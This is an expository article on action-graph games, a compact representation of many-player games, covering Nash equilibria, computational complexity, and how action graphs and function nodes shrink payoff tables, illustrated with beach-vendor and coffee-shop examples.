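# Computing Nash equilibria in action-graph games

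## Games, equilibria and the size of a payoff table

An action-graph game is a compact way to describe a game with many players. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, traditionally describes a game by a table of payoffs. The table grows so quickly with the number of players that it is already impractical for twenty players with a handful of actions each. In 2004 Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown proposed drawing a graph whose nodes are the actions, and letting a player's payoff depend only on the action chosen and on how many players chose the actions linked to it. Researchers mostly want to use this description to compute a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

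### A two-player game in numbers

A game has a finite number of players, each with a finite set of actions. All players choose at the same time, without seeing what the others do. An action profile lists one chosen action for each player. For each action profile, the game assigns every player a number called a payoff, and players prefer larger payoffs.

Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that shows why players might randomise. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 earns 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ, and player 2 earns the reverse. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, write the payoffs like this, with player 1's first:

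| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In each of the four action profiles, one player earns 0 and could earn 1 by turning the coin over, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

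Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7. Player 1's expected payoff, the average over player 2's random choice, is then 0.7 for heads, 0.3 for tails and 0.5 for tossing a fair coin. Player 1's best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies, is to show heads every time. With more players, the expected payoff is the sum over all action profiles of each profile's payoff times the probability that the players' independent choices produce it.

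A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. A mixed strategy earns an average of what its actions earn, so it can only be a best response if every action in its support is also a best response. This makes equilibria easy to check, because only single actions need to be compared. In Matching Pennies, if player 2 showed heads more than half the time, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then do better by always showing tails, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same argument rules out showing heads less than half the time, and it also applies to player 1. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2 and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

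### Existence

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof uses a rule that adjusts any choice of mixed strategies. The rule calculates how much each player's expected payoff would rise if the player switched to each action for certain, counting any loss as zero. It adds each gain to that action's probability, then rescales the player's probabilities to sum to 1. In Matching Pennies, if player 1 plays heads with probability 0.5 and player 2 plays heads with probability 0.7, player 1 would gain 0.2 by switching to heads. The rule therefore raises player 1's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, about 0.58. Player 2 earns 0.5 from either action, so the rule leaves player 2's strategy unchanged.

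The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has at least one fixed point on a space of this shape. Every fixed point is an equilibrium. Each player plays, with positive probability, some action that does no better than the player's average payoff, and the rule adds nothing to that action's probability. If any other action did better than the average, the rescaling would reduce the first action's probability, and the point would not be fixed.

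Nash also proved a version for games with symmetries. If swapping certain players leaves the game unchanged and those players all use the same strategy, the rule gives them all the same new strategy, so the fixed-point argument still works when restricted to such strategies. A symmetric game, where all players have the same actions and payoffs, therefore has an equilibrium in which everybody uses the same mixed strategy.

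In a small example game, four vendors on a beach each choose one of five spots in a line. A vendor earns 12 divided by the number of vendors at the chosen spot, minus the number of vendors at adjacent spots. With vendors at spots 1, 2, 4 and 5, each earns 11 and nobody gains by moving, because the vendors at spots 2 and 4 would each still earn 11 at spot 3 and every other move pays less. In this equilibrium, identical players make different choices. Nash's theorem for symmetric games guarantees a second equilibrium in which all four choose spots with the same probabilities, and searching for it involves five unknowns instead of twenty.

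Many games are only partly symmetric. In an action-graph game, everyone who picks a given action earns the same, so players with the same action set are interchangeable and form a player type. If the beach had two ice cream sellers who could stand anywhere and two fruit sellers confined to the western end, the game would have two types. In *Action-Graph Games*, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat call a game with k types k-symmetric. Every such game has an equilibrium in which players of the same type use the same strategy. Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2008) used this fact in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* to build an algorithm for games with few types.

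### Why computers look for approximate equilibria

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium, but its probabilities may be irrational even when the payoffs are rational. Nash's own paper includes a simplified three-player poker game with rational payoffs, in whose only equilibrium the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, roughly 0.308. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium in rational numbers, but games with three or more players may not. A program that starts from rational payoffs and only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides cannot produce an irrational number, which is why Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, judged approximation to be probably unavoidable in general.

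The usual target is an ε-equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 shows heads with probability 0.55. Player 2 earns 0.5 on average whichever side they show, and player 1 could raise their average from 0.5 to 0.55 by always showing heads, so this is a 0.05-equilibrium.

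Schoenebeck and Vadhan observe that if the players of this game show heads with probabilities p and q, then both probabilities lie within 2ε of 1/2 in every ε-equilibrium. The players' best responses would earn 1/2 + |q − 1/2| and 1/2 + |p − 1/2|. Their actual payoffs always sum to 1, so the two possible gains add up to |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|. Neither gain exceeds ε in an ε-equilibrium, so this sum, and therefore each of its terms, is at most 2ε.

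In other games, an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose a player has two actions worth 1 and 1 − ε, whatever the others do. Always choosing the worse action is compatible with an ε-equilibrium, but it is as far as possible from the player's exact equilibrium strategy, which is always to choose the better one. An ε-equilibrium only limits how much each player can gain by deviating.

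A stricter definition requires every action in the support to come within ε of the best one. A player with actions worth 1 and 0 who plays the second with probability ε loses only ε on average, which meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, because the second action falls short by 1. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives a fast way to turn an approximate equilibrium of the looser kind into one of the stricter kind, with a larger error that is roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small. The choice of definition therefore seldom matters for questions about which games are hard.

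### The size of the table

The normal form of a game is the table that lists every player's payoff for every action profile. If there are n players and player i has |Aᵢ| actions, there are |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ| profiles, and the table holds n times that many numbers. Matching Pennies needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers, and the beach game needs 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500. If each player has five actions, a ten-player game needs 10 × 5¹⁰ = 97,656,250 numbers, an eleven-player game needs 537,109,375, and a twenty-player game needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

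Computation is a problem as well as storage. In the ten-player game, the expected payoff of a single action is an average over the 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of actions the other nine players might choose, and algorithms that search for equilibria compute such averages repeatedly.

Yet the rule of the beach game fits in a sentence, and still would with forty vendors. Large games that people care about usually have some structure of this sort, and a succinct representation uses it to store the payoffs in far fewer numbers than the normal form. Kearns and colleagues proposed one of the best known, the graphical game, in which each player is a node of a graph and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. If ten players with five actions each form a ring, each player has two neighbours, so their payoffs depend on three actions and fill a table of 5³ =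 125 numbers. The whole game then takes 1,250 numbers instead of nearly 98 million.

A short description of a game is of little use unless an algorithm can work with it directly. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly scheme that gives each game of interest a short ID number. The ID is very compact, but an algorithm would have to expand it into the full payoff table before computing anything.

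In a circuit game, which Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied, a small logical circuit computes the payoffs of any action profile. Nearly every succinct representation can be written as a circuit game, but this generality makes expected payoffs hard to compute, because the circuit gives the payoffs of one profile at a time and an expected payoff averages over exponentially many profiles. Schoenebeck and Vadhan showed that most of the equilibrium problems they considered are at least as hard for many-player circuit games with two actions per player as for two-player games in table form.

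A compact representation of a game is useful when algorithms can work on it directly, with a running time that depends on its length and not on the length of the full payoff table. Graphical games make this possible for computing expected payoffs. Several older equilibrium algorithms spend most of their running time on that calculation, so they become exponentially faster on graphical games while their output stays the same.

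### Fast, slow and hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length N, such as N² or N³. In exponential time, the number of steps can grow by a constant factor with each unit added to the input, as 2ᴺ does. At N = 50, N² is 2,500 and 2ᴺ is about 10¹⁵. Whether an algorithm is polynomial depends on what counts as the input. One that is polynomial in the size of the normal form still takes time exponential in the number of players, because the payoff table grows exponentially with that number.

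NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm. Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, can be NP-complete because some games, such as Matching Pennies, have none.

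NP-completeness does not suit the problem of finding a mixed equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. NP-complete problems seem to be hard largely because they may have no solution. If such a problem could be reduced to finding an equilibrium, every "no" answer in NP would have a short, checkable proof, and few theorists believe that.

The class PPAD does fit. Its defining problem uses a directed graph in which every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other endpoint of a line. One must exist, because a line in a finite graph has to stop somewhere. But the graph has exponentially many nodes and comes only as a short program that computes the node before and the node after any given one, so following the line to its end may take exponentially many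 steps. PPAD contains every problem that translates into this search in polynomial time, and a problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and all the others translate into it.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a three-player game in normal form is PPAD-complete, with ε as part of the input. Within months Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Researchers think PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than for NP-complete problems, because PPAD problems could all be solvable in polynomial time even if NP-complete problems are not.

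Treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree, and some hard graph problems become manageable when the resemblance is close. *Treewidth* (Marx, 2017) uses a definition based on overlapping groups of nodes, called bags, that together cover the graph and are arranged in a tree. The two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags containing any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

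Five spots in a line, with an edge between neighbours, fit into the bags {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}, so the treewidth is 1, as it is for every tree with at least one edge. Adding an edge between spots 5 and 1 turns the graph into a cycle. A cycle needs at least one bag of three spots, and the bags {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {1,4,5} are enough here, so the treewidth is 2. A square grid with k nodes on each side, for k of at least 2, has treewidth exactly k, so a street map can have a large treewidth even though each crossing has at most four neighbours.

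A low treewidth helps because a program can go through the bags one by one and track only the possibilities inside the current bag. Marx gives the example of choosing the most valuable set of nodes in which no two are adjacent. Given a tree decomposition of width w, the running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and exponentially only with the width, by a factor of 2ʷ.

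## Action-graph games: payoffs that depend on counts of nearby actions

A graphical game is small only if many pairs of players never affect each other. On the beach, any two vendors might choose the same spot, so there are no such pairs. The payoffs are still easy to describe, because a vendor's payoff depends only on how many others are close by, not on who they are or on anyone further away. Action-graph games use both facts to represent the payoffs in smaller tables.

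### Three kinds of structure

Three small games help distinguish the kinds of structure. In each, three players choose red or blue, so the normal form has 3 × 2³ = 24 payoffs.

In the ring game, player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's colour, player 2 for matching player 3's, and player 3 for matching player 1's. A player who fails to match earns 0. Player 3's choice never affects player 1's payoff, whichever colour player 1 picks. This is called strict independence. The ring game has no other structure. If exactly one of the other two players chooses red, player 1's payoff depends on which of them it is, and player 2's choice affects player 1's payoff whichever colour player 1 picks.

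Graphical games, whose nodes are players, exploit strict independence. Kearns and colleagues joined the players with undirected edges. In the ring game, these edges would form a complete graph and save nothing. Some later work, such as Jiang's *Representing and Reasoning with Large Games* (2011), uses arrows instead, so the graph can show that player 2 affects player 1 but not the reverse. Each player then needs a table covering two players' colours, and the three tables hold 12 payoffs in total.

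In the crowd game, each player earns the number of other players who chose the same colour. The game is anonymous, meaning that payoffs depend on how many players took each action and not on which players did. A table with one payoff for each colour and each possible number of other players choosing it (0, 1 or 2) has only 6 entries. But a player who changes colour always changes both of the other players' payoffs by 1, so the game has no independence of any sort.

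In the club game, a player who chooses blue earns 0, and a player who chooses red earns the sum of the other red players' numbers. If player 1 chooses red, she earns 2 if only player 2 joins her, 3 if only player 3 does and 5 if both do. Nobody can affect the payoff of a player who has chosen blue, but any two players who choose red affect each other's payoffs. This is called context-specific independence, because the actions players choose determine whether they affect each other's payoffs. Representing the game as a graphical game still takes all 24 payoffs, and a table of counts cannot represent it because payoffs depend on which players choose red, not just how many.

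The beach game combines anonymity with context-specific independence and has no strict independence.

### Local-effect games

Economists have studied vendors on a beach since Harold Hotelling's 1929 work on business locations, usually with two or three sellers on a continuous line. In *Local-Effect Games*, Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz (2003) replaced the line with a graph whose nodes are actions, which can also describe sellers around a lake, coffee houses on a street grid, or guests at a party looking for a quiet room. They studied context-specific independence because they believed it was more common in real games than strict independence.

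In a local-effect game, a player who chooses action i pays the cost

Fᵢᵢ(cᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼᵢ(cⱼ),

where cⱼ is the number of players on action j and the sum runs over the actions other than i. The function Fᵢᵢ gives the cost of crowding at i itself, and Fⱼᵢ gives the cost that players at j impose on players at i. The graph has an edge from j to i unless Fⱼᵢ is always zero. The beach game fits this form if crowding costs 12 − 12/c at a spot with c vendors and each vendor at an adjacent spot costs 1. A vendor's payoff is then 12 minus the cost.

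Some of these games are certain to have a pure equilibrium. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz showed that a game has a potential function if the effect between two actions is the same in both directions and proportional to the number of players. This function assigns each action profile a number that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone switches action. A profile with the lowest potential is a pure equilibrium, because no player can lower their own cost by switching.

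For the beach game, the potential is the sum of two parts. The first adds up the crowding costs for 1, 2, …, c vendors at each spot, where c is the number of vendors there. The second adds up the products of the vendor numbers at each pair of adjacent spots. With one vendor each at spots 1, 2, 4 and 5, the crowding part is 0 and the two occupied adjacent pairs contribute 1 each, so the potential is 2. If the vendor at spot 1 moves to spot 3, that vendor's cost rises from 1 to 2 and the potential rises from 2 to 3. No arrangement has a potential below 2, because four vendors on different spots always occupy at least two adjacent pairs, and two vendors sharing a spot add 6.

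Apart from a few special cases, such as games with only two actions, no other local-effect games have a potential function. Some of these games still have pure equilibria. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz proved this for games where sharing an action with other players lowers a player's payoff no more than being next to the same number of players, and where each extra player lowers it no more than the one before. Their proof adds the players one at a time and lets each newcomer take the action with the highest payoff. But they also found a game with eleven players and three actions that has no pure equilibrium, which they confirmed by checking every possibility.

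They then let players switch one at a time to their best response, on five graphs with up to 200 players. These games had logarithmic costs and no potential function, but the process still settled on pure equilibria, usually within a second. On a five-by-five grid with 200 players, each corner had 15 or 16 players and each place beside a corner had 7, because corners have only two neighbours and are therefore more attractive.

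Local-effect games require that all players have the same actions, that effects between two actions run in both directions or in neither, and that each payoff be a sum with a separate term for each action. The last restriction excludes, for example, a game in which a vendor earns 12 divided by the total number of vendors at the same and adjacent spots. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Bhat and Leyton-Brown, 2004) keeps the graph of actions, drops all three restrictions, and adapts an existing equilibrium algorithm to the resulting games.

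### The definition

A basic action-graph game consists of:

- a set of n players;
- a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, where the sets of different players may overlap, and A is the set of all distinct actions;
- a directed graph whose nodes are the actions in A, with edges from a node to itself allowed;
- a payoff function u_α for each action α.

The neighbourhood of an action α is the set of actions with an edge into α. A configuration gives the number of players who chose each action, and a configuration over a neighbourhood gives these numbers only for the actions in it. The function u_α assigns a payoff to every configuration over α's neighbourhood that can occur when at least one player has chosen α. Jiang and colleagues describe play as each player putting one token on a node. A player's payoff depends only on which node they chose and how many tokens are on each node with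 an edge into it.

Bhat and Leyton-Brown originally used a single payoff function for the whole game. They required it to give an action the same payoff under any two configurations that agree on that action's neighbourhood. Jiang and colleagues use a separate payoff function for each action, which describes the same games.

In the beach game there are four players, and every player has the same five actions. Each spot has an edge to itself, because sharing a spot affects the payoff, and edges to the spots next to it. The neighbourhood of spot 1 is therefore {1, 2}, and that of spot 3 is {2, 3, 4}. The whole payoff function for spot 1 fits into a table of ten numbers:

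| | Nobody at spot 2 | 1 vendor at spot 2 | 2 vendors at spot 2 | 3 vendors at spot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vendor at spot 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 vendors at spot 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |
| 3 vendors at spot 1 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| 4 vendors at spot 1 | 3 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark combinations that would need more than four vendors. Gambit, a widely used software package for computing equilibria, reads action-graph games from files that store payoffs similarly. According to *Solving large structured games* (Jiang, 2016), such a file lists each configuration followed by its payoff, so one entry for spot 1 would hold the counts 1 and 1, then the payoff 11.

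Players who share a node share its payoff function. Two vendors at spot 3 always earn the same amount, and each reduces the payoff of a vendor at spot 2 by the same amount. If only one vendor had to pay rent at spot 3, that vendor would need a separate node for it. Giving one of the four vendors a private copy of all five spots raises the number of stored payoffs from 80 to 236, partly because the tables now record whether a vendor at a neighboring spot is the one with private copies, even if this doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Function nodes are extra nodes that can add up the vendors on both copies of a spot, which removes this waste.

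### How much the beach game shrinks

A vendor's payoff depends only on how many of the other three vendors are at its own spot and at each adjacent spot. For a vendor at spot 1, each of the others is at spot 1, at spot 2 or elsewhere, which gives 10 possible combinations of counts. For a vendor at spot 3, each is at spot 2, 3 or 4 or elsewhere, which gives 20. The two end spots and three middle spots together require 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80 payoffs. With n vendors on the same five spots, the total is n(n + 1)(n + 4)/2.

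A symmetric table uses the counts but ignores the graph. For each spot, it stores a payoff for every way of distributing the other vendors over all five spots, which gives 5 × 35 = 175 numbers with four vendors. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, give the general size as a·C(n + a − 2, n − 1) for n players and a actions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. They point out that counting only the opponents keeps the table smaller. An array that also counted the player's own action would have 350 entries in the beach game, half of them unnecessary.

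Every vendor can affect every other vendor, so the graphical game connects all of them, and each vendor's payoff table covers the actions of all four. The tables hold 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 payoffs in total, the same number as the normal form.

| Representation of the beach game | Payoffs with 4 vendors | Payoffs with 20 vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | 2,500 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Graphical game | 2,500 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
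| Action graph with separate nodes for each vendor | 984 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Symmetric table | 175 | 44,275 |
| Action graph with shared nodes | 80 | 5,040 |

Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Scaling Up Game Theory*, explains that action graphs are compact because players can choose actions that are not neighbours and because many action profiles produce the same configuration. The row with separate nodes benefits only from the first property, through its missing edges, and its size still grows exponentially with the number of vendors. A vendor at spot 3 no longer distinguishes spot 1 from spot 5, but with twenty vendors, each of the other 19 still has four possible positions, which makes 4¹⁹ combinations. Shared nodes avoid this growth because they replace each vendor's position with a few counts.

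With five spots, the graph saves much less than the counts do, but it becomes essential when there are many actions. On a beach with 50 spots and 20 vendors, a symmetric table would hold about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ payoffs, while the action graph needs 74,340. The symmetric table works well when there are many players and few actions. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman solve an example with 100 players and three actions, whose table holds only 15,150 payoffs.

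### A bound on the size

Let I be the largest in-degree in the graph, meaning the size of the largest neighbourhood, and let |A| be the number of distinct actions. Jiang and colleagues proved that a basic action-graph game with n players stores at most

|A| · C(n − 1 + I, I)

payoffs. The proof repeats the counting from the beach in general form. Suppose that one player has chosen an action α whose neighbourhood contains d actions. Each of the other n − 1 players is either on one of those d actions or elsewhere, so a configuration divides n − 1 players among d + 1 bins.

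Any such division can be drawn as a row of n − 1 dots and d bars, with the bars separating the bins. For spot 3 on the beach, with bins for spots 2, 3 and 4 and for elsewhere, the row ●|●●|| means that one of the other vendors is at spot 2 and two are at spot 3. A row has n − 1 + d symbols, and choosing which of them are bars determines the division, so there are C(n − 1 + d, d) divisions. For spot 3 that is C(6, 3) = 20. Some divisions may be impossible if some players cannot use certain actions, but that only makes the table smaller. The number of divisions grows with d, so no action needs more than C(n − 1 + I, I) payoffs, and summing over all actions gives the bound.

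C(n − 1 + I, I) is the product of the fractions (n − 1 + j)/j for j from 1 to I. Each fraction is at most n, so the game stores at most |A| · nᴵ payoffs. If the in-degree stays fixed as players join, the size is polynomial in the number of players. For the beach game with 20 vendors, the bound |A| · C(n − 1 + I, I) is 5 × C(22, 3) = 7,700. The true number is 5,040 because the end spots have only two neighbours.

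The bound is of little use if the in-degree grows with the number of actions. For example, if a vendor's payoff depended on how many different spots were occupied anywhere on the beach, every spot would need edges from nearly all the others.

Actions can also represent choices other than location. Jiang and colleagues describe a job market in which people choose one of three fields and one of four levels of higher education, or stop after high school. The reward for a qualification depends on how many people have the same one, the same level in a related field, or the next level up or down in the same field. There are 13 actions, but no neighbourhood has more than five. With 20 players, the action graph needs at most 552,552 payoffs, compared with about 1.8 billion for a symmetric table.

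### Encoding other games

Any normal-form game can be written as an action-graph game by giving each player a private node for each of their actions and drawing an edge to it from every node of every other player. Each node holds 0 or 1 players, so a configuration records what every other player did. An action of player i needs one payoff for every combination of the other players' actions, so the total number of payoffs is the same as in the normal form. The 20 private nodes of such a beach game would each need 5³ = 125 payoffs, or 2,500 in total, as before.

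This also means that a game without structure remains exponentially large as an action-graph game, because any representation has to store every payoff when the payoffs are all unrelated numbers.

An action graph never stores more payoffs than the normal form. Each payoff in an action graph is for one action and one configuration that can occur. For each of these payoffs, we can choose an action profile that produces the configuration and a player in that profile who chose the action. The normal form has a payoff for this player and profile, and different payoffs in the action graph always lead to different player-profile pairs. The edges take extra space, but Jiang and colleagues show that the size of the normal form outweighs it.

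An action-graph game can encode a graphical game by giving each player a separate set of action nodes and drawing edges between the sets of neighbouring players. For ten players in a ring with five actions each, this gives 50 nodes. Each node has edges from the ten actions of the player's two neighbours and needs 5 × 5 = 25 payoffs, so the total is 1,250, the same as in the graphical game. The general bound of more than 4.6 million payoffs is too loose to be useful here. It counts configurations in which all nine other players choose among the ten neighbouring actions, when only two of them can.

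A symmetric game is simpler still. All players share all the nodes, and every node has edges from every node, including itself. Its payoff functions are then the columns of the symmetric table. The three small games with red and blue show the savings side by side:

| | Normal form | Graphical game | Symmetric table | Action graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring game (strict independence) | 24 | 12 | cannot describe it | 12 |
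| Crowd game (anonymity) | 24 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Club game (context-specific independence) | 24 | 24 | cannot describe it | 15 |

In the club game, each player has a private red node and a private blue node. A red node has edges from the other two players' red nodes and needs four payoffs, while a blue node has no incoming edges and needs one.

### Several types of vendor

Bhat and Leyton-Brown's original example of a game with more than one player type has chocolate and vanilla vendors at four locations on a beach. Jiang and colleagues extended it into the ice cream vendor game, which has three types. Ice cream vendors and strawberry vendors can choose any of four locations. The third type can sell either product, but only at the two western locations.

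The action graph has eight nodes, I1 to I4 for selling ice cream at each location and S1 to S4 for selling strawberries. Ice cream vendors choose among the four I nodes, strawberry vendors among the four S nodes, and flexible vendors among I1, I2, S1 and S2. A vendor's payoff falls when competitors sell the same product at the same or an adjacent location, and rises when vendors of the other product are nearby. The neighbourhood of I1 is therefore {I1, I2, S1, S2}, and the neighbourhood of I2 has six actions. Any two vendors can be close enough to affect each other, so a graphical game would be no smaller than the normal form.

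The configurations that can occur at a node depend on which vendor is there, because the action sets only partly overlap. Suppose there is one ice cream vendor and one flexible vendor. If the ice cream vendor is at I1, the flexible vendor must be at I1, I2, S1 or S2, all of which are neighbours of I1, so four configurations are possible. If the flexible vendor is at I1, the ice cream vendor may be at I1, at I2, or out of range at I3 or I4, which gives three configurations. Two configurations occur in both cases, so the payoff function for I1 covers five in total.

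Adding vendors does not change the graph. With ten vendors of each type, the normal form would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ payoffs. By the counting argument, applied to each node separately, the action graph needs at most about 6.7 million.

The ice cream vendor game is 3-symmetric and each type has four actions, so searching for an equilibrium in which vendors of the same type use the same strategy involves 12 probabilities, regardless of the number of vendors.

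## Function nodes and additive payoffs

On the beach, a vendor alone at spot 3 with two others at adjacent spots earns 10, whether those two are both at spot 2, both at spot 4, or one at each. The basic action graph still stores this payoff three times, because spots 2 and 4 have separate edges into spot 3 and are counted separately. This duplication is small here but becomes very large when a payoff depends only on the total, the maximum or the parity of the counts at dozens of actions. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2006) removes much of it by adding nodes that don't represent actions to the graph.

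### Coffee shops on a grid

The main example is the coffee shop game. Each of n players either opens a shop on one of the B blocks of a rectangular grid or stays out of the market. A shop's payoff depends on how many players chose the same block, how many chose the surrounding blocks and how many chose any other block.

Every block can affect every other, so the basic action graph needs edges from all B blocks into each block. Its payoff tables for the blocks then hold B · C(n − 1 + B, B) numbers, about 1.3 billion for ten players on a five-by-five grid. Most of these numbers are duplicates, because moving a competitor from one distant block to another changes the configuration but not the payoff.

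Jiang and Leyton-Brown gave each block two extra nodes. One adds up the shops on the surrounding blocks, and the other adds up the shops on all the remaining blocks. The block then has only three incoming edges, from itself and from these two nodes. Each of the other n − 1 players is on the same block, on a surrounding block, elsewhere on the grid or out of the market. There are C(n + 2, 3) ways to divide n − 1 players among four such groups, so the tables for all the blocks hold

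B · n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

payoffs. The total grows with the cube of the number of players and only in proportion to the number of blocks.

| Coffee shop game on a 5 × 5 grid | Payoffs with 5 players | Payoffs with 10 players |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | 59,406,880 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Basic action graph | 593,775 | about 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Action graph with the extra nodes | 875 | 5,500 |

In their experiments on this grid, Jiang and Leyton-Brown could not fit the normal form into memory for more than five players. They went up to 16 players with the action graph, which stores 20,400 payoffs at that size.

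The beach game shrinks in the same way. Each of the three inner spots gets one extra node that counts the vendors at the two adjacent spots, and a single edge from this node replaces the two separate edges. The payoff at an inner spot then depends only on how many of the other three vendors are at the spot and how many are next to it, which gives 10 combinations instead of 20. The end spots have only one adjacent spot and keep their tables of 10. The game now needs 50 payoffs instead of 80, and with 20 vendors it needs 1,050 instead of 5,040. All five spots also have identical tables, because the payoff depends on these two numbers in the same way at every spot.

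### The definition

A function node is a node that no player can choose. Its function assigns a number to every configuration over the node's neighbours, and this number takes the place of a count. If the function node has an edge into an action, this number becomes part of the configuration that determines the action's payoff. A function node can also have an edge into another function node.

Jiang and colleagues require that the edges among function nodes form no cycles, because otherwise the nodes' values might not exist. If node p had the value q + 1 and node q had the value p + 1, no pair of numbers would satisfy both rules. Cycles among actions don't cause this problem. Spots 1 and 2 on the beach have edges in both directions, but their counts come from the vendors' choices, not from each other. Every function node must also have at least one outgoing edge, since it would otherwise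 affect nothing.

Action graphs can describe the same games with or without function nodes. One can remove the function nodes by drawing an edge from one action to another wherever a chain of function nodes connects the two, then filling in the larger payoff tables. The resulting basic graph stores at least as many payoffs as the original.

A function node can compute something other than a sum. In a parity game, an action's payoff is 1 if the number of players on its neighbouring actions is even and 0 if it is odd. On the beach, with each spot's neighbourhood as before, the basic graph would store 80 payoffs. If each spot instead has a function node that computes whether the number of vendors in its neighbourhood is even or odd, the spot has one incoming edge and two payoffs, so 10 numbers are enough for any number of vendors.

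Gambit's *The action graph game (.agg) file format* lists only four basic kinds of function node. They give the sum of the neighbours' counts, whether anybody chose any neighbour, the highest-numbered neighbour that somebody chose, or the lowest-numbered one. Each kind also has a version with a weight for every action. There is no parity node, but a sum node is an acceptable substitute. Each spot then needs a payoff for every possible total, which makes 20 numbers for four vendors instead of 10.

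### When the description stays short

The functions take up space as well as the payoffs. Jiang and colleagues show that the whole description stays polynomial in the number of players, actions and function nodes under three conditions:

- the number of edges into any action stays below a fixed limit;
- every function node with an edge into an action has only polynomially many possible values;
- every function has a description of polynomial length, such as a formula.

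An action needs at most one payoff for each combination of its neighbours' values. A neighbouring action has at most n + 1 possible counts, and a neighbouring function node has polynomially many values, so an action with at most a fixed number of neighbours needs only polynomially many payoffs. If a function has no short formula and must be stored as a table, the number of edges into its node must also stay below a fixed limit.

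Without the condition on the number of values, an action could have a single incoming edge, from a function node, and still need a huge table. Suppose a function node in the beach game multiplied the counts at spots 1 to 5 by 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and added the results. With four vendors, every count is between 0 and 4, so the counts are the sum's base-5 digits and the sum identifies the whole arrangement. Each spot would need only one incoming edge, from this node. But each spot's table would still need 35 payoffs, one for each way to place the other three vendors, so the game would need 175 payoffs, as many as the symmetric table.

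A simple aggregator is a function node that adds up the counts of some actions. Its value is always between 0 and n and its function is trivial to write down, so only the limit on edges into actions matters. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the bound for basic graphs, |A| · C(n − 1 + I, I), holds for games whose function nodes are all simple aggregators, where I is now the largest number of edges into any action. Their proof assumes that no action affects another by two routes. If a payoff depended on the totals of two overlapping groups of actions, one player could raise both totals at once. The two totals could then take n² combinations of values, compared with n(n + 1)/2 for separate groups.

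### Contributions that combine in any order

Expected payoffs can be slow to compute even when a game has a short description. The standard method adds players to the graph one at a time, so it must be able to update a function node's value without a record of every earlier player's action. Jiang and Leyton-Brown defined a class of function nodes that allow this.

A function node is contribution-independent if all its neighbours are actions and its value combines one fixed number per player. Each neighbouring action α has an integer weight w_α, and the node has an operation ∗ that gives the same result in whatever order and grouping one applies it. The node's value is then

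w_a ∗ w_b ∗ w_c ∗ …,

with one term for each player who chose a neighbouring action. The operation must also run in polynomial time.

For a simple aggregator, every weight is 1 and the operation is addition. For parity, the weights are also 1, but the operation is addition modulo 2. If the actions are bids in an auction, the weights can be the bids and the operation can be the maximum, so that the node's value is the winning bid.

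Two layers of function nodes can compactly express the number of occupied spots on the beach. The first layer has a node for each spot, with the value 1 if anybody is there and 0 if not, and the second has a single node that adds up these values. With four vendors, between one and four spots are occupied, so each spot's table needs only four payoffs. But the second-layer node is not contribution-independent. If three spots are occupied and a fourth vendor arrives at spot 2, the number rises to four only if spot 2 was empty, which the old total does not show.

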